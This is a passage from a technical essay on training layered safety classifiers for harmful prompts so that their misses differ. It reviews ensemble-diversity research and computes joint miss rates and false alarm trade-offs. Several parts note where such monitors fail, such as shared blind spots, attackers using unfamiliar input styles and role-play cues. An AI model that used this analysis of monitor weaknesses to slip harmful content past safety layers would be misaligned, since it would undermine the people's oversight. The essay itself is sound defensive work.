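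Brown and colleagues first derived a looser limit, M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. According to Reeve and Brown, later work lowered it to 1. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) extended the limit of 1 to nearly any loss that can grow without bound, so it also applies to classifiers that output probabilities, even though those outputs are bounded. With λ above 1, training would reward one member for assigning a harmful text a probability of harm close to zero, which makes its own loss enormous, while the other members keep the average prediction reasonable.

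Problems begin before λ reaches 1. With the average score F held fixed, the training rule pushes each member towards (y − λF)/(1 − λ). For a harmful text with F = 0.7, that target is 1.3 at λ = 0.5, 3.7 at λ = 0.9 and 30.7 at λ = 0.99. Jeffares and colleagues describe a similar effect. In their account, the method is equivalent to training members separately on targets shifted to compensate for the group's error, and the shift grows steeply near λ = 1.

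Reeve and Brown explain why large values of λ can also hurt performance on new data. They measure an ensemble's flexibility by its degrees of freedom. This number is the sum, over all training examples, of how much the ensemble's output on an example would change if that example's label changed slightly. An ensemble with many degrees of freedom fits the training labels closely, including the wrong ones.

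Reeve and Brown's exact results apply to members that each compute a weighted sum of fixed features. As λ rises, the training error falls but the degrees of freedom increase, and they increase faster as λ approaches 1. For 100 members with 10 features each, their formula gives 10 degrees of freedom at λ = 0 and as many as 1,000 at λ = 1. Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, so Reeve and Brown call diversity a form of inverse regularisation. They also prove that if the labels contain any random noise, some λ below 1 has a lower expected error than λ = 1.

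The best value of λ can still be very close to 1. On one data set about robot arm movements, it was about 1 minus a trillionth. When λ was tuned automatically on 20 data sets, the average chosen value ranged from 0.47 to 0.99, and was 0.99 on nine of them. Small differences near the top of the range can matter, so a developer can't pick a conventional value and expect it to work.

Safety labels are noisy, although the noise consists of flipped labels rather than small numerical errors. Raising λ to make layers differ may therefore make the group reproduce more of the annotators' scattered mistakes. No value of λ fixes systematic gaps in the labelling policy, because every member learns from the same wrong target.

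### From squared error to missed inputs

The ambiguity identity is exact, but it applies to the squared error of an average. A developer can conclude that the method will reduce the harm that gets past a set of safety layers only if squared error tracks misses, the average behaves like the system's actual combination rule, and the differences learned in training appear on new inputs.

Squared error is only loosely related to misses. A layer that raises its score on a harmful text from 0.8 to 1.0 reduces its squared error but doesn't catch any more texts. If outputs can exceed 1, a score of 1.4 has the same squared error as 0.6, although both are above the threshold and 1.4 is the clearer catch. The table also shows that the same ensemble error can occur with either one flag or two.

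How well averaging stands in for the any-flag rule (block if at least one layer flags) can be calculated. Suppose that two layers' outputs are simply their decisions, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. On a harmful input the ensemble's squared error is then 1 if both layers miss, 1/4 if one does and 0 if neither does. Averaged over all harmful inputs, the loss becomes

(1 − λ/2) × average miss rate + (λ/2) × joint miss rate.

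Even at λ = 1, the joint miss rate gets only half the weight, so a one-point cut in the layers' average miss rate is worth as much as a one-point cut in the joint rate. Under the any-flag rule the joint miss rate is all that matters. Under the confirm rule (block only if both layers flag), more joint misses at a given average mean fewer misses overall, so the method pushes in the wrong direction. It suits a system that averages its layers' scores, as Cunningham and colleagues' system does for escalated conversations. (Real training uses continuous scores, because a 0-or-1 decision gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so these weights are only a guide.)

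Spreading the scores can also change the output of an any-flag system when the average score stays the same. Two layers that both score a harmful text 0.4 miss it, but if their scores spread to 0.2 and 0.6, one of them catches it. On a harmless text, spreading scores of 0.3 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.6 causes a false alarm. The ensemble error is unchanged in both cases. Since the standard penalty applies to harmful and harmless examples alike, it can both turn joint misses into catches and turn correct passes into false alarms. Whether the system improves depends on how often each change occurs once the developer resets the thresholds to give the same total false alarm rate as before.

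The inference from training data to new inputs is weakest for large models. The identity implies that ambiguity can't exceed the average member error, since the ensemble error can't be negative. In *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020) apply this to modern networks, which developers commonly train until they fit their training data almost perfectly. Once every member is right about every training example, the members can't disagree on that data. The layers' misses on new inputs then depend on how each network generalises, which the penalty doesn't directly control. This is likely to apply to guard models built from large language models if developers train them to a very low training loss.

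### Versions for classification

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. If a layer assigns probability p to a harmful text being harmful, this loss is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Jeffares and colleagues define diversity for any loss as the average member loss minus the ensemble loss, which turns the ambiguity identity into a definition. With cross-entropy and averaged probabilities, the two layers' outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 on a harmful text have a diversity of 0.01, and outputs of 0.4 and 1.0 have a diversity of 0.10. These values are close to the ambiguities in the squared-error example, and the outputs 0.4 and 1.0 still lose a flag. For smooth losses, Jeffares and colleagues show that diversity equals the members' spread around the average, weighted by how sharply the loss curves.

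Buschjäger and colleagues reached a similar result by approximating the loss around the ensemble's average output. For squared error the approximation is exact. For cross-entropy calculated from raw scores, the leftover term is bounded, but for the log loss calculated directly from probabilities it can become arbitrarily large when a member is confidently wrong. Their practical training loss avoids the approximation by mixing the two extremes directly:

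λ × ensemble loss + (1 − λ) × average member loss.

This is the second form of the original loss, with squared error replaced by any other loss function. They show that it includes several earlier methods, among them the "modular loss" that Webb and colleagues proposed in 2019.

In *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the computation that negative correlation learning requires. They trained one network instead of eight, split its final features into eight groups and attached a small classifier to each group. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network from 77.39% to 79.05%, compared with 78.39% for a deep-ensemble baseline. With a 101-layer network, the gain over a deep-ensemble baseline was only 0.27 percentage points. They reported no margins of error for these figures.

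It is also unclear whether negative correlation caused the gain. The loss printed in the paper adds the distance between each classifier and the group instead of subtracting it. This would reward agreement and contradicts the decomposition from which Zhang and colleagues derive the loss, so it may be a misprint. Either way, eight classifiers that share almost the whole network would be poor candidates for independent safety layers, because if the shared part doesn't represent what makes a text harmful, all eight will probably miss it.

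None of these losses counts misses directly. That would require the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* explains that this loss has no comparable additive decomposition. A majority vote of three layers shows why. Suppose two layers flag a text and one passes it. If the text is harmful, the average member error is 1/3 and the vote is right, so combining the layers lowers the error by 1/3. If the text is harmless, the average member error is 2/3 and the vote is wrong, so combining them raises the error by 1/3. The three decisions are identical in both cases, so no measure based only on the decisions can give the amount to subtract from the average error, as ambiguity does for squared error.

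The same is true of two layers under the any-flag rule, where disagreement helps on harmful texts and hurts on harmless ones. The theory replaces a single diversity term with an effect of diversity that depends on how the labels are distributed. Its conclusion is that developers should balance diversity against the members' accuracy rather than try to maximise it.

### Small networks and large ones

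That balance seems to depend on the size of the members. Buschjäger and colleagues trained ensembles of 16 networks on CIFAR-100, varying λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They tested three kinds of member with the same basic design but different capacities.

| Member | Best range of λ |
|---|---|
| 88,100 parameters, with weights and signals restricted to −1 or +1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 88,100 ordinary parameters | 0.8 to 0.9 |
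| 706,468 ordinary parameters | 0 to 0.7 |

For all three, a higher λ increased diversity and reduced the accuracy of the individual members. For the weakest networks, the benefit of combining them outweighed the loss in individual accuracy. For the largest, separate training did about as well as any moderate penalty, and accuracy fell once λ passed 0.7. Buschjäger and colleagues conclude that members should be trained more independently as they become more capable. The third form of the loss also predicts this, since a more capable member can do more of the ensemble's task alone.

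The largest members in this experiment had fewer than a million parameters, while a typical guard model has hundreds of millions or billions. In a safety system, the method is more plausible for small classifiers that use limited or different features. Reeve and Brown's favourable regression results come from that kind of setting. Each of their 100 members had its own ten randomly generated features, so none could reproduce the average. But it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the penalty and how much from fitting 100 very weak models to the data jointly. A safety developer who could train one stronger classifier would not need to choose how to train many weak ones.

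### Learner collusion

At λ = 1 the members are trained to minimise the error of their averaged scores, so this should be the best setting for a system that averages scores. Jeffares and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained ensembles of several designs, with the members trained either separately or jointly, and compared the accuracy of the averaged probabilities.

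| Member | Number of members | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (0.5×) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (1×) | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% |

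Joint training did worse in every comparison, by 4 to 14 percentage points. At about the same time, Abe and colleagues also found it consistently worse.

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the loss to "learner collusion", in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average. The calculation with F + c and F − c shows why this can happen, since at λ = 1 the offset c does not change the training objective. The resulting ambiguity is large, but the members may have learned nothing different about the data.

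Such an ensemble is fragile on new inputs because the offsets have to keep cancelling. Two members that output 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.7, and if the higher output drops by 10%, the average falls to 0.66. If the members output 3.7 and −2.3 instead, the average is still 0.7, but the same 10% drop in the higher output reduces it to about 0.52, close to a threshold of 0.5.

They looked for three signs of collusion in ensembles of small networks on four regression data sets. Diversity stayed low for most values of λ but rose steeply near λ = 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant from each member's output, with the constants chosen to leave the ensemble's predictions unchanged, usually removed about half of the diversity at λ = 1. Randomly removing 20% to 60% of the members raised the error sharply near λ = 1 but little elsewhere. On one of the four data sets,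 a large rise in diversity hardly affected the ensemble's test error, so collusion doesn't always increase that error noticeably.

The constant offsets are particularly useless for safety layers. If one layer's scores are all 0.3 too high and another's are all 0.3 too low, a developer who sets each layer's threshold to achieve a chosen false alarm rate will move the thresholds by the same amounts, so every decision stays the same, and so does φ. Calibrating the layers therefore removes the ambiguity that comes from constant offsets.

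The dependence on missing members would also make safety layers harder to update. Developers replace and retrain layers as new attacks appear, and a jointly trained layer may perform well only alongside the exact versions of the others it was trained with. Separate training lets developers replace one layer without retraining the rest.

Webb and colleagues had reported related failures in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2020), as Jeffares and colleagues recount. In their jointly trained ensembles, some members did far better than others on test data. Webb and colleagues called this model dominance, and Jeffares and colleagues regard it as a symptom of collusion. Webb and colleagues also re-examined earlier work that had reported excellent results from two forms of joint training, and found that its code had trained the members separately.

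Lee and colleagues suggested a competing explanation in 2015, that joint training fails because all the members receive identical gradients, the signals used to update each network. Jeffares and colleagues reply that the gradients are identical only when the ensemble averages raw scores. When it averages probabilities, the members receive different gradients, but joint training still does badly.

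These results are strong evidence against λ = 1 and weaker evidence against moderate values. In Jeffares and colleagues' image experiments, the damage typically appeared only as λ approached 1. They suggest that partly joint training may be worth pursuing, but their first attempts to keep the cooperation while preventing the collusion failed. In Buschjäger and colleagues' largest networks, moderate values were safe but brought little or no clear benefit over separate training.

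### Experiments with language models

Results on images may not carry over to guard models, which usually start from language models. In his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), David Yunis tested a version of the method on small Transformer language models. He trained them on a collection of simple stories and measured how well an ensemble of six predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but very different topics.

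Yunis trained the models one after another because joint training can easily collapse to poor solutions. Comparing each new model with all the earlier ones would have taken too much memory and disk space, so at each step he picked one earlier model at random and rewarded the new one for differing from the average of the two. He tried three measures of difference: the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), the squared difference between the predicted probabilities, and the difference in the probability of only the correct next word or word fragment.

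| Ensemble | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Separately trained, no penalty | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Correct answer only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |

None of the three differed significantly from the ensemble without a penalty, even after tuning. Combining models still helped, since the unpenalised ensemble did better on the Wikipedia text than a single larger model trained with a similar amount of compute.

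Yunis offers two explanations. First, a language model spreads its probability over thousands of possible next words, so it can satisfy the penalty by rearranging probabilities among words that hardly matter. The version that considers only the correct answer prevents this, but it did no better than chance variation could explain. Second, he notes that the penalty rewards disagreement even when the earlier model was right. A harmful-or-harmless classifier has only two possible answers, so it has less room to rearrange probabilities without meaningful effect. The second problem still applies fully, because when one layer correctly flags a text, another can only decide differently by missing it.

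The experiment is weaker evidence against Liu and Yao's original method than against this variant, because in the original all the members adjust to one another, whereas here the earlier models stay fixed and only the new one changes. The test was also extreme. A cross-entropy of 7.68 means that the ensemble typically gave the correct continuation a probability of about 1 in 2,200, and small improvements in what the models had learned might not show up so far from their training data.

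The larger difficulty for a safety developer is that these experiments measured accuracy or loss, not φ. Yunis's table is consistent with members that erred on somewhat different text but also became somewhat worse individually, and a developer would need to know which of the two happened. To find out, they could train two layers with several values of λ, set the thresholds to keep the pair's total false alarm rate constant, and record each layer's miss rate and the joint miss rate on harmful inputs that neither layer saw in training. The baseline would be layers trained separately with different random seeds.

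## Other penalties that reward disagreement

Negative correlation learning pushes each layer's output away from the group's average. Other penalties push apart the layers' predicted probabilities, their internal features, their sensitivity to changes in the input, or their weights. Every layer still trains on the whole labelled set, with a loss of the form

loss = error on the labels − strength × difference between the layers.

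These methods help only if the difference they reward leads to different misses on new harmful inputs.

### Penalties on predictions

The most direct penalties reward layers for giving the same text different probabilities of being harmful. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average of the layers' probabilities) − average of the layers' H,

where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a prediction. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5, so the divergence is large when the layers are each confident but contradict one another. With natural logarithms, it is 0.64 for predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 but only 0.02 for 0.8 and 0.6. The formula doesn't contain the label, so a disagreement earns the same reward whether or not it includes the right answer.

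A variance penalty does use the label, because it rewards variance in the probabilities that the layers give to the correct answer, after rescaling. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) justifies it with upper bounds. For averaged probabilities, the ensemble's cross-entropy is at most the average member's cross-entropy minus this variance term. For a majority vote, the bound on the error rate is four times the corresponding difference, which makes it loose. If three independent classifiers each err on 5% of inputs, the bound is 7.3%, but their majority vote errs on only 0.7%. Neither bound covers the any-flag rule.

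Calculating these penalties takes almost no time. The main drawback is that training the layers together requires keeping all of them in memory. A developer who trains two layers one after the other can avoid this by running the finished layer over the labelled set once and storing one probability per text.

### Why the reward hurts large networks

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested such penalties on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Most ensembles had four members with the same architecture. They used a variance penalty, two versions of the Jensen–Shannon penalty, and a fourth equivalent to the generalised form of negative correlation learning. Each penalty could reward or discourage diversity, at various strengths.

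| Members | Diversity rewarded | Diversity discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 56% of 82 got worse, 4% improved |
| Large networks | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% did not change significantly | 74% of 149 did about as well or better |

On ImageNet, ensembles of three larger networks were 71.49% accurate with ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 71.10% at λ = 0.5 and 70.16% at λ = 0.9, in the notation of negative correlation learning. Small and large networks also differed in this way on newly collected test images and on tabular data, where networks of intermediate size fell in between.

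Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the members are already confident and right. Suppose two layers both give a harmful text a 0.99 probability of being harmful. Neither can go above 1, so they can differ noticeably only if one gets worse. If one drops to 0.6, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0 to 0.14, but the average probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.80 and the ensemble's cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.23. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions, while small networks are more often unsure or wrong, and in those cases changing one member can correct the ensemble.

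To check this, they looked at the test images on which the reward had produced the most disagreement, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. As they point out, a reward that affected only mistakes would have to detect mistakes perfectly. Two other results fit the explanation. Large networks that predict unbounded numbers could benefit from the reward, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The reward also did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions.

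### From averaged scores to joint misses

These experiments scored the average of the members' predictions, not joint misses. Under the any-flag rule, only one layer has to flag a harmful text. If one layer's score drops from 0.99 to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the other layer still catches the text. Some of the damage that Abe and colleagues measured would therefore not cause joint misses.

Under the any-flag rule, spreading two scores apart does more damage on harmless texts, because it can lift one of them over the threshold. If a penalty flips one layer's correct decision in 0.1% of a million daily conversations, nearly all of them harmless, it creates about 1,000 false alarms a day. The penalty has no benefit for harmful conversations that both layers already caught.

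The developer then has to raise the thresholds to get the false alarm rate back down, so each layer misses more. Two layers that each miss 5% of harmful inputs with a φ of 0.5 will both miss the same input 2.6% of the time. If a penalty lowers φ to 0.3, the pair improves only if each layer's miss rate stays below about 7.5%. Accuracy figures for averaged predictions can't show whether a penalty meets that condition, but they do show that large networks trained with one become less accurate individually. A safety developer should expect the same loss.

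With the any-flag rule, a developer could reward disagreement on harmful examples and agreement on harmless ones, which would avoid training the layers to raise different false alarms. (The confirm rule needs the reverse.) But if both layers already catch nearly all the harmful training examples, the reward would still mostly train one of them to be less confident on harmful examples it had caught, and it might then miss similar texts later.

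### Penalties on internal features

Two layers that rely on different features of a text might miss different texts, even if they agree on everything in the labelled set. A penalty can therefore compare the layers' activations instead of their outputs. One measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For a batch of texts, let K be a table of inner products between one layer's activations on every pair of texts, after subtracting the average activation, and let L be the same table for the other layer. Then

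CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the same pairs of texts are similar in both layers, and close to 0 if the layers' similarity patterns are unrelated. Yunis again trained models one after another, and added CKA to each new model's loss to penalize similar features. This requires running an earlier model on every batch and keeping its internal activations. Storing those activations in advance would take far more space than storing one probability per text.

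The CKA penalty worked well on images. Yunis trained ensembles on small ImageNet pictures, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined features to classify CIFAR-100 pictures. Accuracy was 35.7% for ensembles trained with the penalty, 29.8% for ensembles whose members were trained separately from different random starts, and 25.1% for a single network four times as wide. The penalised ensembles had extracted more information that was useful on a new task. However, the linear classifier had labels for the new task and could use every member's features at once, whereas safety layers decide separately. We also can't tell from the gain whether individual members made errors on different pictures.

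The same penalty did not improve language modelling. In the Wikipedia test that Yunis also used for negative correlation learning, the cross-entropy was 7.69 ± 0.03 with the penalty and 7.68 ± 0.02 without it, and four variants of the penalty scored between 7.69 and 7.72. The models' activations had become dissimilar, but the gradients of their prediction loss were still very similar, whereas on images the gradients had diverged too. Yunis concludes that the language models had satisfied the penalty without really changing their predictions.

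A safety layer could do the same by computing a large feature for, say, text length and then ignoring it in its final score. Yunis suspects that language modelling uses so much of a model's capacity that little is left for real alternatives. A guard model starts out as a language model but only has to make a two-way decision, so it could behave like either of his cases.

CKA also penalises some similarity that good layers need, because the features of two layers that both recognise harm must have something in common. Ramé and Cord's 2021 method instead penalises conditional redundancy, the information that two members' features share once the label is known. This is a better target for safety layers, because if the features that determine two layers' decisions share no information among harmful texts, the decisions can't share any either, and φ is 0. But estimating shared information between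 long lists of activations requires training another network alongside the layers, and low redundancy on the training examples doesn't guarantee low redundancy on new attacks.

### Penalties on gradients and weights

The input gradient shows which small changes to an input would change a layer's score most. Some penalties push two layers' input gradients towards being perpendicular, so that a small change that fools one layer has little effect on the other. Words can't change slightly, so for text the gradient has to be taken with respect to the numerical vectors that represent them. Training also takes considerably more compute, because each step has to differentiate a gradient. The penalty controls only small changes, while an attacker can rewrite or translate a whole request. Researchers reported that several diversity penalties made ensembles more robust to attack, but much of the gain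 disappeared in tests with stronger attacks.

Pushing networks' weights apart is an even less direct way to make them disagree. Reordering a network's internal units changes its weights but not its outputs, so two networks can have very different weights and still make identical decisions.

In a more selective version, Yunis trained a network, identified the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, and stopped the next network from using them. He first tested this on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture, but ordinary networks used only the digit. After several rounds, swapping the vehicle changed most of the predictions, which shows that the later networks had learned to use it. They also made more errors on new pictures, because vehicles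 are harder to recognise than digits.

The method gave no clear gain on ordinary photographs. Its ensembles reached 30.4% in the CIFAR-100 test, compared with 29.8% for ensembles of separately trained networks. Features were about as similar across members in both kinds of ensemble. Yunis thinks the later networks had probably found the same features again in a different arrangement.

### Giving more weight to earlier errors

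A developer can also make layers differ by changing how much each training example counts. In boosting, each new classifier gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. AdaBoost.NC, which Wang, Chen and Yao introduced in 2010, also accounts for how the classifiers' errors are related.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, combine reweighting with a penalty on predictions. In their method, EDDE, every network trains on the whole labelled set. Each new one copies the early layers of the previous network as a starting point and earns a reward for differing from the ensemble so far. The method also raises the weight of each example that the latest network got wrong. For a two-way classifier, the new weight, relative to 1 for other examples, is

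weight = e^(error + agreement).

Here the error is the probability that the latest network gave to the wrong answer, and the agreement is 1 minus the gap between that probability and the earlier ensemble's. The weight is about 2.7 if only the latest network is confidently wrong, and about 7.4 if the earlier ensemble is too. This weighting suits the any-flag rule, where a harmful text gets through only if all the layers miss it.

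Wrong labels look just like shared errors. Suppose an annotator marks an obvious phishing email as harmless and all the existing layers flag it. The rule gives this example about 7.4 times its normal weight, which teaches the next layer to let phishing through. If 10 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels of this kind and the layers get everything else right, those 10 examples go from 1% of the total weight to about 7%. The next layer may well differ from the others, but only because it has learned the annotators' mistakes.

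EDDE limits the influence of wrong labels by calculating the example weights from scratch each round. Ordinary boosting multiplies the weights from one round to the next, so a wrong label can gain influence each time. A developer can reduce this risk by having people check the most heavily weighted examples before training continues.

Reweighting can't repair gaps in the labelling policy either, because the output of a layer that has learned such a gap matches the label, so the example's weight stays the same. Reweighting also has no errors to act on if the first layer fits every training example perfectly, as large networks often do.

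The measured gains are small. On CIFAR-100, EDDE reached 73.86% accuracy without its reward for different predictions, 74.38% with the reward at a strength of 0.1, and 72.47% at a strength of 1. Copying the early layers mattered more, since accuracy fell to 70.78% without copying under the same limited training budget.

EDDE was 1.08 and 0.84 percentage points more accurate than a single network at classifying film reviews as positive or negative in two collections. AdaBoost.NC gained only 0.26 and 0.12 points, but in these runs it trained its members on subsamples, which may have weakened them. Sentiment classification is closer to safety classification than image recognition is. However, these results don't separate the effect of rewarding disagreement from that of copying, and they measure accuracy instead of joint misses.

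Yunis also tried reweighting on his language models, giving more weight to words that an earlier model had predicted badly or been unsure about. The four versions scored 7.65 or 7.66, compared with 7.68 ± 0.02 for separately trained models, and he found no significant difference. One possible reason is that training can't remove some errors. Another is that difficult examples already dominate ordinary training, so giving them more weight leads to much the same model.

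### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

All the methods so far reward differences on labelled examples. If the layers already get those examples right, disagreement can only make their predictions worse. Two methods from 2022 avoid this by training the classifiers to fit the labels and disagree only on separate, unlabelled inputs.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a labelled set in which all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. A classifier can fit these labels by recognising either the animal or the background. The labels don't determine how to classify a cow in the desert, so two classifiers can disagree about it while still fitting the labelled set, and this disagreement can reveal a second way to do the task. Similarly, if nearly all the harmful prompts in a labelled set use role-play, one layer might learn to detect role-play and another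 to detect the dangerous request itself.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT. It first trains one classifier normally. The second classifier then trains on the same labels with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. If the two give an input probabilities p and q of being harmful, the penalty is

−log[p(1−q) + (1−p)q].

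The expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers would disagree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is 1.71 when both give 0.9, and 0.20 when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues train the classifiers in sequence because training them together was unstable.

Their justification is a worst-case argument. They assume that some classifier is right about both the labelled and the new inputs. This classifier must be among those that fit the labels, but nobody knows which one it is. The first classifier's error on the new inputs therefore cannot exceed its greatest disagreement there with any classifier that fits the labels equally well. D-BAT looks for a classifier that comes close to this maximum.

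Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several small classifiers, called heads, on top of one shared network. They object to rewarding opposite answers, because a classifier that reverses another's answers always disagrees with it while using the same features. DivDis instead minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Another term keeps each head's share of positive answers near an expected value, so that a head can't bring the mutual information to zero by giving every unlabelled input the same answer. A training step takes about twice as much computation as usual, because the network processes an unlabelled batch along with each labelled one.

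DivDis then chooses one head by asking for labels on the inputs where the heads disagree most. The main test was Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background improved by more than 15%. In tasks where a misleading cue matched the labels perfectly, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

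These results support using DivDis to find one good classifier, but a layered safeguard uses all of its classifiers. If one classifier detects dangerous requests and another detects only role-play, the second may add little except false alarms on fiction. Keeping both makes sense only if both cues really indicate harm and the classifiers fail on different inputs.

Full disagreement is also a bad goal for an any-flag system. If two layers disagree on every unlabelled text, one of them always flags, and the system blocks the whole pool. If each flags half of the pool independently, the system blocks 75% of it. DivDis's penalty would also penalise two good layers whose errors are independent. In a pool that is half harmful, two such layers with 5% error rates have a mutual information of about 0.38, out of a possible 0.69, because both are usually right. The penalty is appropriate only where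 the labels don't determine the answer.

Both methods therefore depend on where the unlabelled inputs come from. If the animal and the background always conflict in the unlabelled pictures, an animal classifier and a background classifier give opposite answers every time, which D-BAT rewards. If the two cues are unrelated, the classifiers' answers are independent, which DivDis rewards. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared the two methods on an artificial task and on real data sets, and found that neither was always better and that performance depended heavily on how often the cues conflicted in the unlabelled data.

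A safety developer could use recent traffic as the pool, but it is mostly harmless and much of it resembles the labelled set, so disagreement on it would mainly produce false alarms. A pool of unusual prompts or attempted attacks fits the assumption better. In a toy example, Pagliardini and colleagues generated the unlabelled inputs by perturbing existing ones, and a developer could rewrite labelled prompts in new styles. Either way, the layers learn to differ only on the kinds of input in the pool, and an attacker may use another kind. Yunis rejects methods that need data from the new setting because people may not know in advance what that setting will be.

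The methods also may not scale to guard models. Abe and colleagues list D-BAT among the methods whose benefits had appeared only with small networks. DivDis's heads also share one network, so they share its blind spots. A cautious developer could use either method to find ambiguous prompts, have people label them, and retrain every layer on the enlarged set. This would give each layer more information about such prompts, but because all the layers would learn from the same new labels, φ could rise even as the joint miss rate fell.

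## Different architectures and pretrained models

A developer can also build the layers from different models and train each one normally on the whole labelled set. No penalty pushes the layers to disagree, so none of them has to become less accurate to be different. The hope is that one model will catch harmful texts that another misses.

"A different model" can mean a different architecture, a different pretrained model or a different developer. The architecture is the arrangement of a network's computations, for example how it passes information from one word to the next. A pretrained model has already learned from a huge body of text or images, and fine-tuning then adjusts it to the safety labels. The developer chose that data and usually trained the model further to follow instructions.

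To change only the design, a team would have to train two designs on the same data. For large language models this costs too much for most safety teams, so a team that wants another design usually downloads another company's model, which changes all three things at once. The three may not matter equally. A new design trained on the old data adds no new information, whereas a new pretrained model may have been trained on text about kinds of harm that the labelled set leaves out. It may not have, though, because companies collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web.

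### Changing only the random seed

The smallest possible change is to train two networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tried this with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet. Exactly one of the two networks was right on 8.5% of images, a rate they call error inconsistency.

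For two networks that each err at rate p and have an error inconsistency of e, the identity for the joint miss rate gives

φ = 1 − e/(2p(1−p)).

ResNet-50 errs on about 23.5% of the test pictures, so an error inconsistency of 8.5% corresponds to a φ of 0.76.

This is well above the roughly 0.5 that Jiang and colleagues' experiments implied for image networks with different seeds. Part of the gap probably arises because they counted every picture on which two networks gave different answers, including pictures that both got wrong in different ways. When two harmful-or-harmless classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong, but treating all the image networks' disagreements that way makes φ look too low. The figure of 0.76 is the better baseline, although it rests on one retrained network.

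A new seed probably changes a guard model even less than it changes these image networks, which started from random weights. Two guard models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with nearly the same weights, and the seed affects only the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added parts. For a linear probe, the seed may change nothing. The usual training loss for such probes, with a small penalty on large weights, has a single best solution, so every fully trained probe reaches that solution and φ is close to 1.

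### What makes image models err differently

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image models. Some differed from the base ResNet-50 only in training settings such as the learning rate, and others differed in architecture, training objective (what the training rewards) or pretraining data. A better network makes different errors from a worse one, so the main comparison included only networks with 74% to 78% accuracy. The table shows their error inconsistencies converted to φ. The last column gives the joint miss rate of two safety layers that each miss 5% of harmful inputs, if the layers had the same φ as the networks.

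| What differs from the base network | Networks | Error inconsistency | φ | Joint miss rate at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1 | 8.5% | 0.76 | 3.9% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.76 | 3.6–3.9% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 3.1–3.6% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 3.3–3.4% |
| Pretraining data | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 | 2.0–3.3% |

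Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge, in the order of the rows. The first three rows and the last support this fairly well. The position of training objectives in that order is less certain, because only two networks represent them and both fall inside the range for architectures. One of the two, a small vision transformer trained partly to imitate another network, also differs from ResNet-50 in architecture.

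Changing the architecture alone helps only a little. The average φ for the 17 architectures is about 0.67, and even the most different one, a vision transformer, has a φ of 0.60. With a φ of 0.67, a second safety layer would catch about 31% of what the first one misses, compared with 23% for a new seed and 95% for an independent layer.

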